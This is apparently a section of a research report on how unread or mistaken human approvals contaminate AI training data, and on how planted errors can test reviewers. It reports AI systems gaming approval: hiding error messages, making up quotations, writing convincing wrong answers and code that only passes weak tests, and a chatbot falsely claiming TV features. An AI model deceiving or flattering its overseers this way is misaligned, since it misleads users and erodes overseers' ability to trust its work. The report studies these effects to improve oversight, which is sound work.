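Programmers also approve AI output when they merge it into a project's main code, usually through a pull request that colleagues can review first. A merge records a team's decision, so it seems a much better label than a keypress, but its quality depends on whether anyone on the team read the change.

Qwen already uses merged code to train models. *The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that turns GitHub pull requests into exercises. It separates the merged fix from the tests that came with it, restores the earlier version of the software and rewards a model for writing a fix that passes the tests. The pipeline keeps an exercise only if the tests fail before the original fix is applied and pass afterward.

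This check catches repairs that do nothing, but the repair and its tests come from the same pull request, so they can share a mistake. The Qwen team found tests that checked something unrelated to the task, and others that required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. The team used another model to filter out exercises with such tests, and training on the rest improved results on two of three benchmarks. The team doesn't report how carefully the original reviewers read the pull requests.

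Reviewers at one company have been writing less about the code they review, and may be reading less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end of the period about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

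| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share approved without a comment stayed the same, but the total number of pull requests more than tripled. If all these figures start from the same period, the number with no written comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled. A developer who used this company's merges as positive labels would have about four times as many labels whose record shows at most a click from a human reviewer.

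A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to criticise. He and colleagues also found no sign that reviewers approved AI-written changes with less scrutiny than others. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Review seems to have thinned because the volume of work doubled the load on each reviewer.

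Other evidence also suggests that human review of code has declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests with those of early 2024, before coding agents were in use. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the earlier rate for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites work by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review and that automated agents do much of the review that does take place. Review hasn't declined by every measure, though. The same paper cites a study in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

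### What a revert rate can reveal

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. This suggests that hurried reviewers were not letting in many more severe, obvious failures. If twice as many changes had been breaking the product within days, somebody would probably have noticed and undone them.

The revert rate is less reliable for subtler defects, because a team reverts a change only if someone notices the defect, traces it to that change, and finds it easier to undo the change than repair it. Suppose 5% of merged changes are bad, and people trace 40% of those in time and revert a quarter of the ones they trace. The revert rate is 0.5%. If review gets worse and the share of bad changes doubles to 10%, but people now trace only 20% of them in time because fewer people know the code, the revert rate is still 0.5%.

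Growth in the number of pull requests also lowers the share that are reverts. He and colleagues measured reverts as a share of all pull requests, but a change made in one month may be reverted in a later month, when there are more pull requests. At this company's rate of growth, a one-month delay would reduce the share by about 8%, enough to hide a small deterioration but not a large one. Reverts per developer did rise by an estimated factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

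Teams often fix a bug instead of reverting the change that caused it, so bug fixes are worth counting too. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, while those for new features grew 2.1-fold. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones in AI-written code. They found that, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they don't rule out defects, incidents and maintenance costs that their measures miss.

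A revert is useful evidence that a merged change was bad, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that a change was good. In the example above, removing every reverted change would leave 90% of the bad changes in the training set when review was good and 95% when it was poor.

### Where contamination is documented

None of these accounts reports how many approvals users gave without looking, or how those approvals affected a model. The evidence goes further for some signals than for others.

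| Signal | Use in training | Evidence that unread approvals are among the data |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions and kept edits at Cursor | Documented | None published |
| Accepted outputs in GitHub Copilot | Collection documented, use as labels undisclosed | None published |
| Engineers' messages at Qwen | Documented in an experiment | An example in the judge's instructions, but no count |
| Ratings and hearts at OpenAI and Meta | Documented, with harmful effects | None published; the reported harm came from approval of pleasing answers |
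| Merged pull requests | Documented at Qwen, as a source of exercises and tests | Indirect: less written review at other projects |

Contamination by unread approvals is therefore an inference for all of these products. The inference is reasonable because people approve without looking, as most testers in the Claude Code experiment probably did, and companies train on what people approve. But nobody has traced a particular set of unread approvals into a model and found the damage.

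The damage could be small, because Cursor tests each new version before release, OpenAI and Meta combine user feedback with other rewards, and Qwen leaves silence out of preference learning. But it could grow as agents write more code for each human decision. A company with detailed logs could measure the damage by identifying approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the output, training one model with them and another without, and comparing the bugs in their code.

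## Models trained on approvals that users could not check

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) measured on a small scale how bad approvals affect language models, training them each night on the attempts from that day that a judge had accepted. In a customer-service task, 80% of the accepted attempts had failed, but simulated customers had thanked the model for them.

These customers couldn't see whether the model had done the task, and the conversation gave them no reason to doubt it, so their approvals weren't careless. A reviewer can therefore give a bad approval for at least three reasons: they didn't look, they couldn't see what mattered, or they looked and were persuaded by a wrong answer. J may be near zero in all three cases, but a model trained on the approvals learns something different in each.

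### A model that trains every night

Kongsilp used two small versions of the Qwen team's open model Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Each run repeated the same daily cycle:

1. The model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt.
2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
3. Overnight, fine-tuning on the new lessons and some recent ones adjusts a small set of added weights. The original model stays fixed.
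4. The updated model starts the next day's work, and regularly takes an exam on tasks it never trains on.

The experiments compared several judges in 127 runs, most of them lasting at least two weeks and some a year.

| Judge | What it uses to accept an attempt |
|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user gave, read without error |
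| Self-judgment | The model's own account of what it did |
| Self-judgment with feedback | The same account, plus the user's words |
| Feedback reader | The request and the user's reaction, but nothing the model did |

The feedback reader is a separate small model that stays fixed during a run, so the model in training can't change how it is judged. It classifies each reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear, and only approvals become lessons.

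One benchmark, WebShop, is a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. The model has 15 steps to find and buy what the user asked for, and scores up to 100 for how well the purchase matches the request. The simulated user knows whether the purchase was right. In the other benchmark, τ²-bench, the model is a customer-service agent that changes bookings and orders under a written policy. It succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state, but the customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation.

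When models were judged by the true outcome, their average WebShop score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged themselves also improved at first, but by day 14 they averaged 27, or 23 if they also saw the user's words. Models without this training scored 14.

Most of this improvement came from learning to finish a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. When a WebShop run collapsed, the model had almost stopped buying.

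### Polite thanks taken for success

Kongsilp first tested the feedback reader with a simulated user who reacted plainly, then with one who behaved more like a person and might complain, praise the result, say nothing or give up politely. With the second version of the reader, two of the five runs scored 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

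In one of the three collapsed runs, a shopper asked for men's size 6.5 loafers under $60. The model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader scored this reaction as complete success. All the bad lessons the collapsed runs learned on the first night were of this kind.

The shopper hadn't approved anything, so the mistake was in how the feedback was read. Kongsilp's third version of the reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort provide no training signal, much like reactions in Qwen's neutral category. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, the share of give-ups and polite complaints misread as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%.

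That test was not independent, because Kongsilp built the third version after seeing the second one fail. The instructions for labelling the third version's training data included an example almost identical to one of the recorded give-ups.

With the stricter reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single misread give-up on the first night. If the model bought nothing in about 24 of its first 30 attempts and the user gave up in half of those, there would be 12 chances for a misreading. At a 1% error rate, the probability of at least one would be about 11%, compared with 87% at the earlier error rate.

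The four surviving runs then declined, scoring between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from about two attempts a day, while the runs judged by true outcomes learned from about 20. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined and doubts that scarcity alone explains it, since runs with the first reader had kept their gains on even fewer lessons. But those runs lasted only 14 days, and most of the decline in the four runs came after that point. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would test the scarcity explanation directly.

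### Customers who could not see the database

A stricter reader can't help if the customers themselves are mistaken. Before any training on τ²-bench, Kongsilp ran the third reader on 292 conversations. It found 34 approvals, 20 of which followed failed tasks. Counting every other reaction as a rejection gives a J for each type of task:

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks approved | 50% | 6% |
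| Failed tasks approved | 6% | 30% |
| J | 0.44 | −0.24 |

On airline tasks, customers were five times as likely to approve a failure as a success. One possible reason is that the agent sometimes has to refuse a request that the airline's policy forbids, and customers are probably less likely to thank an agent that correctly refuses than one that wrongly agrees. Kongsilp didn't test this explanation, and 34 approvals are too few for precise rates.

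Only 47 of the 232 conversations accepted during the larger model's training had succeeded. In one of the failures, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer replied that this was perfect and all they needed. The reader correctly classified the reply as approval and accepted the conversation as a training example.

| Model and judge | Successful lessons | Exam tasks passed on day 0 | Exam tasks passed on day 30 |
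|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, feedback reader | 20% | 23% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 100% | 23% | 13% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, feedback reader | 20% | 21% | 15% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 100% | 21% | 13% |

Bad approvals can't explain the whole fall from 23% to 4%, because the same model fell to 13% with perfect labels. With three runs in each condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The smaller model finished slightly higher with the feedback reader, probably because it learned from only about two conversations a day and changed little.

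Performance declined even with perfect labels, partly because about three quarters of the training examples came from airline tasks, where these models succeeded most often. The larger model improved on airline tasks but got worse on retail tasks and on telecom tasks, which it never trained on. The airline results are therefore the best evidence that the approvals did harm. The larger model passed 35% of airline test tasks after training on true outcomes and 2% after training on customers' approvals.

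### What the correlation of −0.81 shows

Kongsilp also compared 97 WebShop runs after 14 days. The larger the share of failed attempts among a run's lessons, the lower its final score tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.81. (A value of −1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly opposite.)

This correlation is partly circular. Lessons drawn from failed attempts can make a model stop buying, but once it has stopped, failed attempts are the only lessons it can supply. The correlation would therefore be negative even if something else had caused the collapse. It is also strengthened by the 25 runs judged by true outcomes, which by design had no failed attempts among their lessons and all scored about 60. Without those runs, the correlation is −0.61. Among the self-judging runs, the share of failures barely distinguished good runs from bad ones.

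The first night provides better evidence, because its lessons came before any decline. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used a feedback reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed. This comparison isn't a randomised experiment, since it combines runs with different readers and simulated users. Adding a lesson from a failed attempt to randomly chosen runs would be a stronger test.

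The results may not carry over to the products described earlier. Every user was simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop user. Most conditions had three to five runs. The models were tiny, and one bad lesson could make up most of a night's training, unlike when a company adds a few thousand mistaken approvals to a large training set. On WebShop, the model also got a second try at rejected tasks and was trained on the comparison under every judge except the true-outcome judge.

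### Do real people make the same mistake?

Human raters also approved failed customer-service conversations. For *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked three people to rate 150 conversations from τ²-bench without telling them whether the agent had succeeded. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of all 150, so a satisfying rating gave almost no information about success.

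The raters agreed closely, but only on how the conversation seemed. In another part of the study, Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately degraded an agent in several ways. The version that people rated highest included a conversation that broke off mid-task.

An AI judge did better when it could see the agent's actions and the customer's goal. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations it judged. But the judge also had instructions to consider whether the agent had resolved the task, while the human panel rated satisfaction and related impressions. The extra information may account for only part of the improvement.

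A user who is satisfied with a failed task isn't always mistaken, though. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users asked agents to carry out tasks on websites. One wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped before sending it and the user gave it the top rating, but the benchmark counted the unsent offer as a failure. Stops that users had requested made up 11.2% of the cases in which agents lost points.

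People can also change their ratings once they learn the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recruited 200 participants for a shopping experiment in which a chatbot had access to product features that the shopper couldn't see. One chatbot had been trained on ratings given immediately after a conversation. Participants rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average at first, but 2.65 once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirements.

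The training had encouraged this gap, because the AI model that played the customer rated each conversation before finding out how the purchase turned out. In one example, the resulting chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Liang and colleagues trained another chatbot on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants rated it 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, and 23% regretted their decision, compared with 64% for the first chatbot. The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

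### Why hiding a failure can pay

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when people rate work they can see only in part. In its example, an AI assistant tries to install software and can hide any error messages.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. If the assistant shows the error message, the user scores the attempt −1. If the assistant hides it, the user might think there is a 75% chance that nothing happened and a 25% chance that the installation failed, and score the attempt −0.25. Hiding the error raises the score by 0.75, although the computer is in the same state. Reinforcement learning on such scores would teach the assistant to hide errors, even if the user always judged reasonably from the evidence on the screen.

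Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a model does worse work to make a good impression, for example by cluttering its output with unnecessary logs. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the person isn't actually the best, it must involve one or both of these problems. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person, and that the person doesn't know how the assistant usually behaves. Someone who knew how often it hid failed installations could allow for that and wouldn't overrate it on average.

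### Wen and colleagues: wrong answers that became more convincing

The best-known experiment on persuasion is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The experiment studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward model's predictions of human approval. People judged answers that two small models gave before and after this training.

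Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program, and could run it on tests they wrote. These judgments measured the effect of the training but weren't used in it. The training rewarded answers to the reading questions based on other people's judgments or preferences, and rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. Wen and colleagues chose those two tests because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests.

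| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The often-quoted increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are percentage-point differences, taken from the first and last rows. Each comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' overall accuracy barely improved, but evaluators approved their answers more often.

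The evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540. They also earned more for correct judgments. But three minutes was too short to read the whole passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Reading that much takes 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. Evaluators could look for the relevant part, but often had to rely on the model's argument and the quotations it chose, some of which it had made up.

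Wrong programs became harder to judge because they were more tangled and could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote while failing many of the benchmark's tests.

### The challenge to that experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded, not for whether it was true. The model in training was given only the start of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

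Chandna and colleagues first used the original code and the general reward model, and again found that the reward rose but accuracy didn't. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the missing-text problems but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore also seems to have depended on the older model or other details of the setup.

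Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, retrain with the other reading reward, or rerun the programming experiment. The programming experiment had milder flaws. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Its result is therefore more reliable than the reading results, though nobody appears to have replicated it independently.

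In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long texts either. They added that many companies still have to shorten texts during training. This fairly describes some real reviewing, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention these restrictions.

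Given this dispute, the reading experiment still shows that training can produce more convincing wrong answers when whatever supplies the approval can't check them, which is also the condition in Lang and colleagues' theory. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading by default. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to using this experiment to estimate how strong the effect is in normal training.

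### Three causes of a bad approval

A stored approval doesn't record why the reviewer gave it, but the reason affects what a model learns from it.

| Why the reviewer approved a bad output | What the approval depends on | What training on it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't look | Nothing in the output | Nothing in particular |
| Couldn't see the result | The visible part of the work | Appearing finished, including by hiding failures |
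| Was persuaded | The case made for the output | More convincing mistakes |

When people approve answers without looking, their approvals only dilute the useful feedback, as in the example of flattering answers. But approvals from people the model has persuaded can be worse than no feedback, because the model can get more of them by improving its arguments without improving its answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but in a shopping test the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and misleading half-truths.

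The causes often overlap. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, false claims about the products' features worked because shoppers couldn't see those features. A reviewer who is too busy to look is also easier to persuade with a confident summary. Still, an organisation can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If reviewers catch more errors when they have more time, they probably weren't looking closely enough before. If extra time doesn't help but seeing the final result does, they lacked information. If they reject a wrong answer on its own but accept it with the model's explanation, the explanation persuaded them.

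### How bad approvals build up over training rounds

A model that trains on its own approved work also changes what people review next. In Kongsilp's collapsed WebShop runs, a model that bought nothing in 30 attempts would have produced about 15 polite give-ups a day. At an error rate of 15.8%, the second reader would have accepted two or three of them as successes. With no real successes to balance them, the next night's lessons would all have been failures again. In the three runs that collapsed on the first night, 96% to 100% of all lessons were failed attempts.

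Scores can also decline more slowly. In five year-long runs, the model judged itself with the help of the user's words. The average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A run judged by true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week onward. Changing how the model stored new lessons didn't prevent the decline in shorter runs.

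Training can reduce a model's errors while a growing share of the remaining errors goes uncaught. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) examines a loop in which an AI checker reviews a small model's answers, a stronger model corrects the rejected ones, and the small model trains on the corrections. Suppose the small model is wrong 20% of the time and the checker misses 40% of those errors. Then 8% of all answers are wrong but approved. The loop never corrects these, so in their theory the error rate settles at up to about 8%, however many rounds of training follow. The checker finds fewer and fewer errors, so the error rate appears to be approaching zero.

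Rajput and colleagues couldn't confirm this limit with real language models, because the training made their small models worse. On school mathematics problems, the true error rate of the delivered answers rose from 14% to as much as 32%, while the checker's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single run with an AI checker, but a company that monitored quality only through its reviewers' approvals would have the same problem.

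A reviewer can also become less effective as the model improves. Rajput and colleagues gave the same checker answers from models of different sizes. It caught 88% of the errors made by a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 45% of those made by one with 14 billion, whose mistakes were presumably subtler. A catch rate measured on an older model may therefore overestimate the rate for a newer one.

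Training on bad approvals doesn't always make a model collapse. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained a model to write small video games, keeping only the games that started without errors and adding them to a set of trusted examples. Over three rounds, the share of new games that started cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. With a lenient filter, 81% of the accepted games didn't start properly, and one round of training produced no gain and no measurable harm.

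In a second experiment, with programming problems, Zhou and colleagues controlled exactly how many of the added solutions were correct.

| Correct solutions among those added | Gain in problems solved |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

The benefit shrank in proportion to the share of wrong solutions, but even a set that was three quarters wrong helped a little. Kongsilp's models collapsed when trained on lessons with a similar share of failures. Zhou and colleagues mixed in trusted solutions and restarted each round from the same earlier model, so one round's mistakes couldn't damage the starting point of the next. Kongsilp's models had no trusted examples and carried every night's changes into the next day. The tasks and models also differed, so it's unclear from this comparison which safeguard mattered most.

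Wrongly rejecting good work did much less harm than wrongly approving bad work. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions from the filter made almost no difference, provided enough remained to fill the training set, whereas replacing a quarter of the set with wrong solutions lowered the gain by about 1.6 points. A developer with plenty of approvals can therefore discard the doubtful ones with little loss. Kongsilp's strict reader did the same but was left with two lessons a day, too few to fill such a set.

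Over many rounds of training, a reviewer's biases may come to dominate the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated training on data filtered by a verifier. As the filtered data accumulate, the original data lose influence and the model converges on what the verifier believes. If the verifier is only slightly biased, the model improves at first, then levels off or declines. A strongly biased verifier makes the model worse and can cause it to collapse. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that the approvals are good enough to keep training on.

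## Testing whether reviewers look: planted errors and other safeguards

Airport baggage screeners pass almost every bag because almost no bag contains a weapon, so their approval rate doesn't show whether they are still looking. Many countries require airports to test them with Threat Image Projection (TIP), software that inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

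The fictional gun is a planted error. The employer knows which bags contain one, so it can calculate a catch rate without waiting for a real weapon. An organisation can use the same method to test the people who review its AI's output.

### Why people miss rare errors

The prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, is one likely reason Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated this effect with 12 volunteers who looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, much like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the 1% rate, each volunteer searched 2,000 pictures to encounter about 20 tools.

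Adding more common targets didn't stop people from missing the rare ones. In a second experiment, miss rates ranged from 11% to 52%, depending on how often each kind of target appeared. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar pattern in a baggage-search game, where players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, targets appear in well under 1% of real cancer screenings and baggage checks.

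Experts are also susceptible. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half were cancers.

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
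|---|---|---|
| Cancers reported (catch rate) | 70% | 88% |
| Normal cases reported (false rejection rate) | 20% | 27% |
| J | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. The settings differed in more than prevalence, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real. The difference in false rejections could be due to chance.

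### Seeing an error and being willing to reject it

Langer and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires people both to detect errors reliably and to intervene effectively. They draw on signal detection theory, in which sensitivity measures the ability to spot errors and response bias measures the readiness to reject.

In the theory's standard form, each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad outputs arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer rejects anything above a certain threshold. Let c be the catch rate, f the false rejection rate and z the function that converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Then:

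- sensitivity, d′ = z(c) − z(f)
- response bias = −[z(c) + z(f)] / 2

A higher bias figure means the reviewer needs more suspicion before rejecting. For the mammograms, bias was −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists were less ready to report a cancer when cancers were rare. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (1.37 compared with 1.79), though that difference is uncertain because there were only 100 cases. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, concludes from a series of experiments that a shift in the threshold is an important part of the prevalence effect but not all of it.

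Raising the threshold when errors are rare can be sensible. If p is the share of outputs that are bad, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should reject an output only when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a bad output as from a good one:

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error)

Suppose a missed error does nine times as much harm as a false rejection. The required ratio is 1 when 10% of outputs are bad and 11 when 1% are. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a constant d′ of 1.8, close to the radiologists' figure in the laboratory.

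| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 81.6% | 33.3% |
| False rejection rate | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| J | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Bad outputs per 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Bad outputs approved per 1,000 | 18 | 7 |

This is why a more reliable AI is harder to supervise. It makes a tenth as many errors, but the number the reviewer misses falls only from 18 to 7. People who rely on the outputs are still better off, but the organisation may keep quoting the old catch rate of 82%, or use the reviewer to justify giving the AI riskier work. The real drop in the catch rate may be steeper, because better models' mistakes also tend to be subtler, as Rajput and colleagues found with an automated checker.

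The effect is only partly a sensible adjustment. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare. Warning them doesn't seem to help. In *Visual Search Gets Real* (Association for Psychological Science), Wolfe recalls that people told about the effect will "say 'yes, yes, yes' and then miss it", and admits to making the same errors as an observer.

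### Planting errors in AI output

The first step is to choose realistic errors. The AI's own past mistakes are a good source, especially those that reviewers approved and somebody discovered later. Evans and colleagues similarly included mammograms that radiologists had originally read as negative but that showed cancer in hindsight. The selection should cover each kind of error that matters, since people can catch most garbled numbers and still miss most errors about reporting rules. It should also include outputs known to be good, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

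The organisation should hide the planted items by making them look like the AI's current output, sending them through the usual queue and spreading them over weeks. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and identity numbers, and no radiologist reported recognising one. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests, an arrangement that would also suit a workplace.

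A planted item must not have real consequences if the reviewer approves it. Wolfe describes how a fictitious patient in a hospital's records can cause one computer to send a bill and another to alert the state board of health. Evans and colleagues blocked their cases from official interpretation, and Anthropic changed only the text on the tester's screen. A company that plants a faulty letter needs software that stops the letter from being posted after approval.

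The organisation should then report the catch rate with its uncertainty. If a reviewer rejects 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The interval accounts for chance variation in a small sample, but not for the possibility that planted errors differ from real ones.

The organisation should decide in advance what it will do if a reviewer catches few of the planted errors. It could reduce the workload, give the reviewer better information or move the work to someone with the right knowledge. It should also have someone recheck a sample of the reviewer's recent approvals, because the reviewer probably missed real errors at a similar rate. If nothing raises the catch rate, the organisation should stop citing the approvals as a safeguard.

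Finally, the planted items have to stay out of the training data. Suppose 1,000 real outputs include 100 bad ones, and the organisation plants another 20. If a reviewer approves everything and nobody removes the planted items, the share of bad outputs in the approved set rises from 10% to 11.8%. Rejected plants can also distort training, because a reward model might learn to recognise the planted errors instead of the real ones. Each item therefore needs an identifier that the training software can read but the reviewer can't see.

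The catch rate is worth keeping with the real labels, because the corrections in the worked example use both that rate and the false rejection rate on the planted good items.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a reviewer's true catch rate is either 20% or 80%, and the employer decides it is 80% if the reviewer rejects more than half of the planted errors. The chance of a wrong decision is the same whichever rate is the true one.

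| Planted errors | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 7 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% |
| 13 | 0.7% |

Seven planted errors are enough to keep the risk below 5%, and 13 to keep it below 1%. Someone who reviews 50 outputs a day, with one planted error per 100, would encounter seven in 14 working days, so an employer could identify the worst rubber-stamping within three weeks.

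Smaller differences take much longer to detect. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from an 80% one with the same 5% risk takes nearly 60 planted errors, or almost six months at that pace. These figures hold only if each planted error is an independent test. Seven versions of the same mistake would mostly show whether the reviewer understands that mistake, so an employer who cares about three kinds of error needs about seven of each.

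### Planted errors can also improve review

If people miss errors because they are rare, planting extra errors might help them find the real ones. Becker and colleagues tested this in four experiments with students who searched for letters on a screen. In the first, 10% of the 250 real trials contained a target, and the researchers mixed in 50 planted trials that all contained one. After each planted trial, the screen showed where the target was. The students found more of the real targets, with no detectable increase in false alarms. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

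In the second experiment, students searched for both a T and an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the difference. By analogy, an employer who plants only wrong sums in AI-drafted letters might make reviewers better at finding wrong sums but not invented legal references.

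Without feedback, only the more frequently planted letter benefited. Adding feedback also produced a small improvement for the letter that made up 20% of the planted targets. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, particularly after a miss, partly because people who never notice a planted target have no reason to think targets are common.

Some evidence comes from airport baggage screening. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners searched five sets of bags. They did better on the fourth set, which contained many more banned items, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where such items were rare again. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with threat image projection (TIP) than at airports without it, though other differences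 between the airports could have contributed.

Using planted errors to improve reviewers' performance conflicts with using them to measure how reviewers normally perform. Evans and colleagues added cases slowly so that cancers remained rare and the radiologists behaved as usual. An employer who plants errors frequently for a month will probably measure a higher catch rate than the reviewers had before, and that rate may not last once the planting stops.

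### Other ways to improve review

Researchers have tried many other remedies for the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues summarise the results.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Showing people which areas they haven't looked at | No improvement |
| Making people wait before they answer | Effect remained |
| Recording people on video | Better detection overall, but rare targets still suffered |
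| Showing the picture in two halves | No improvement |
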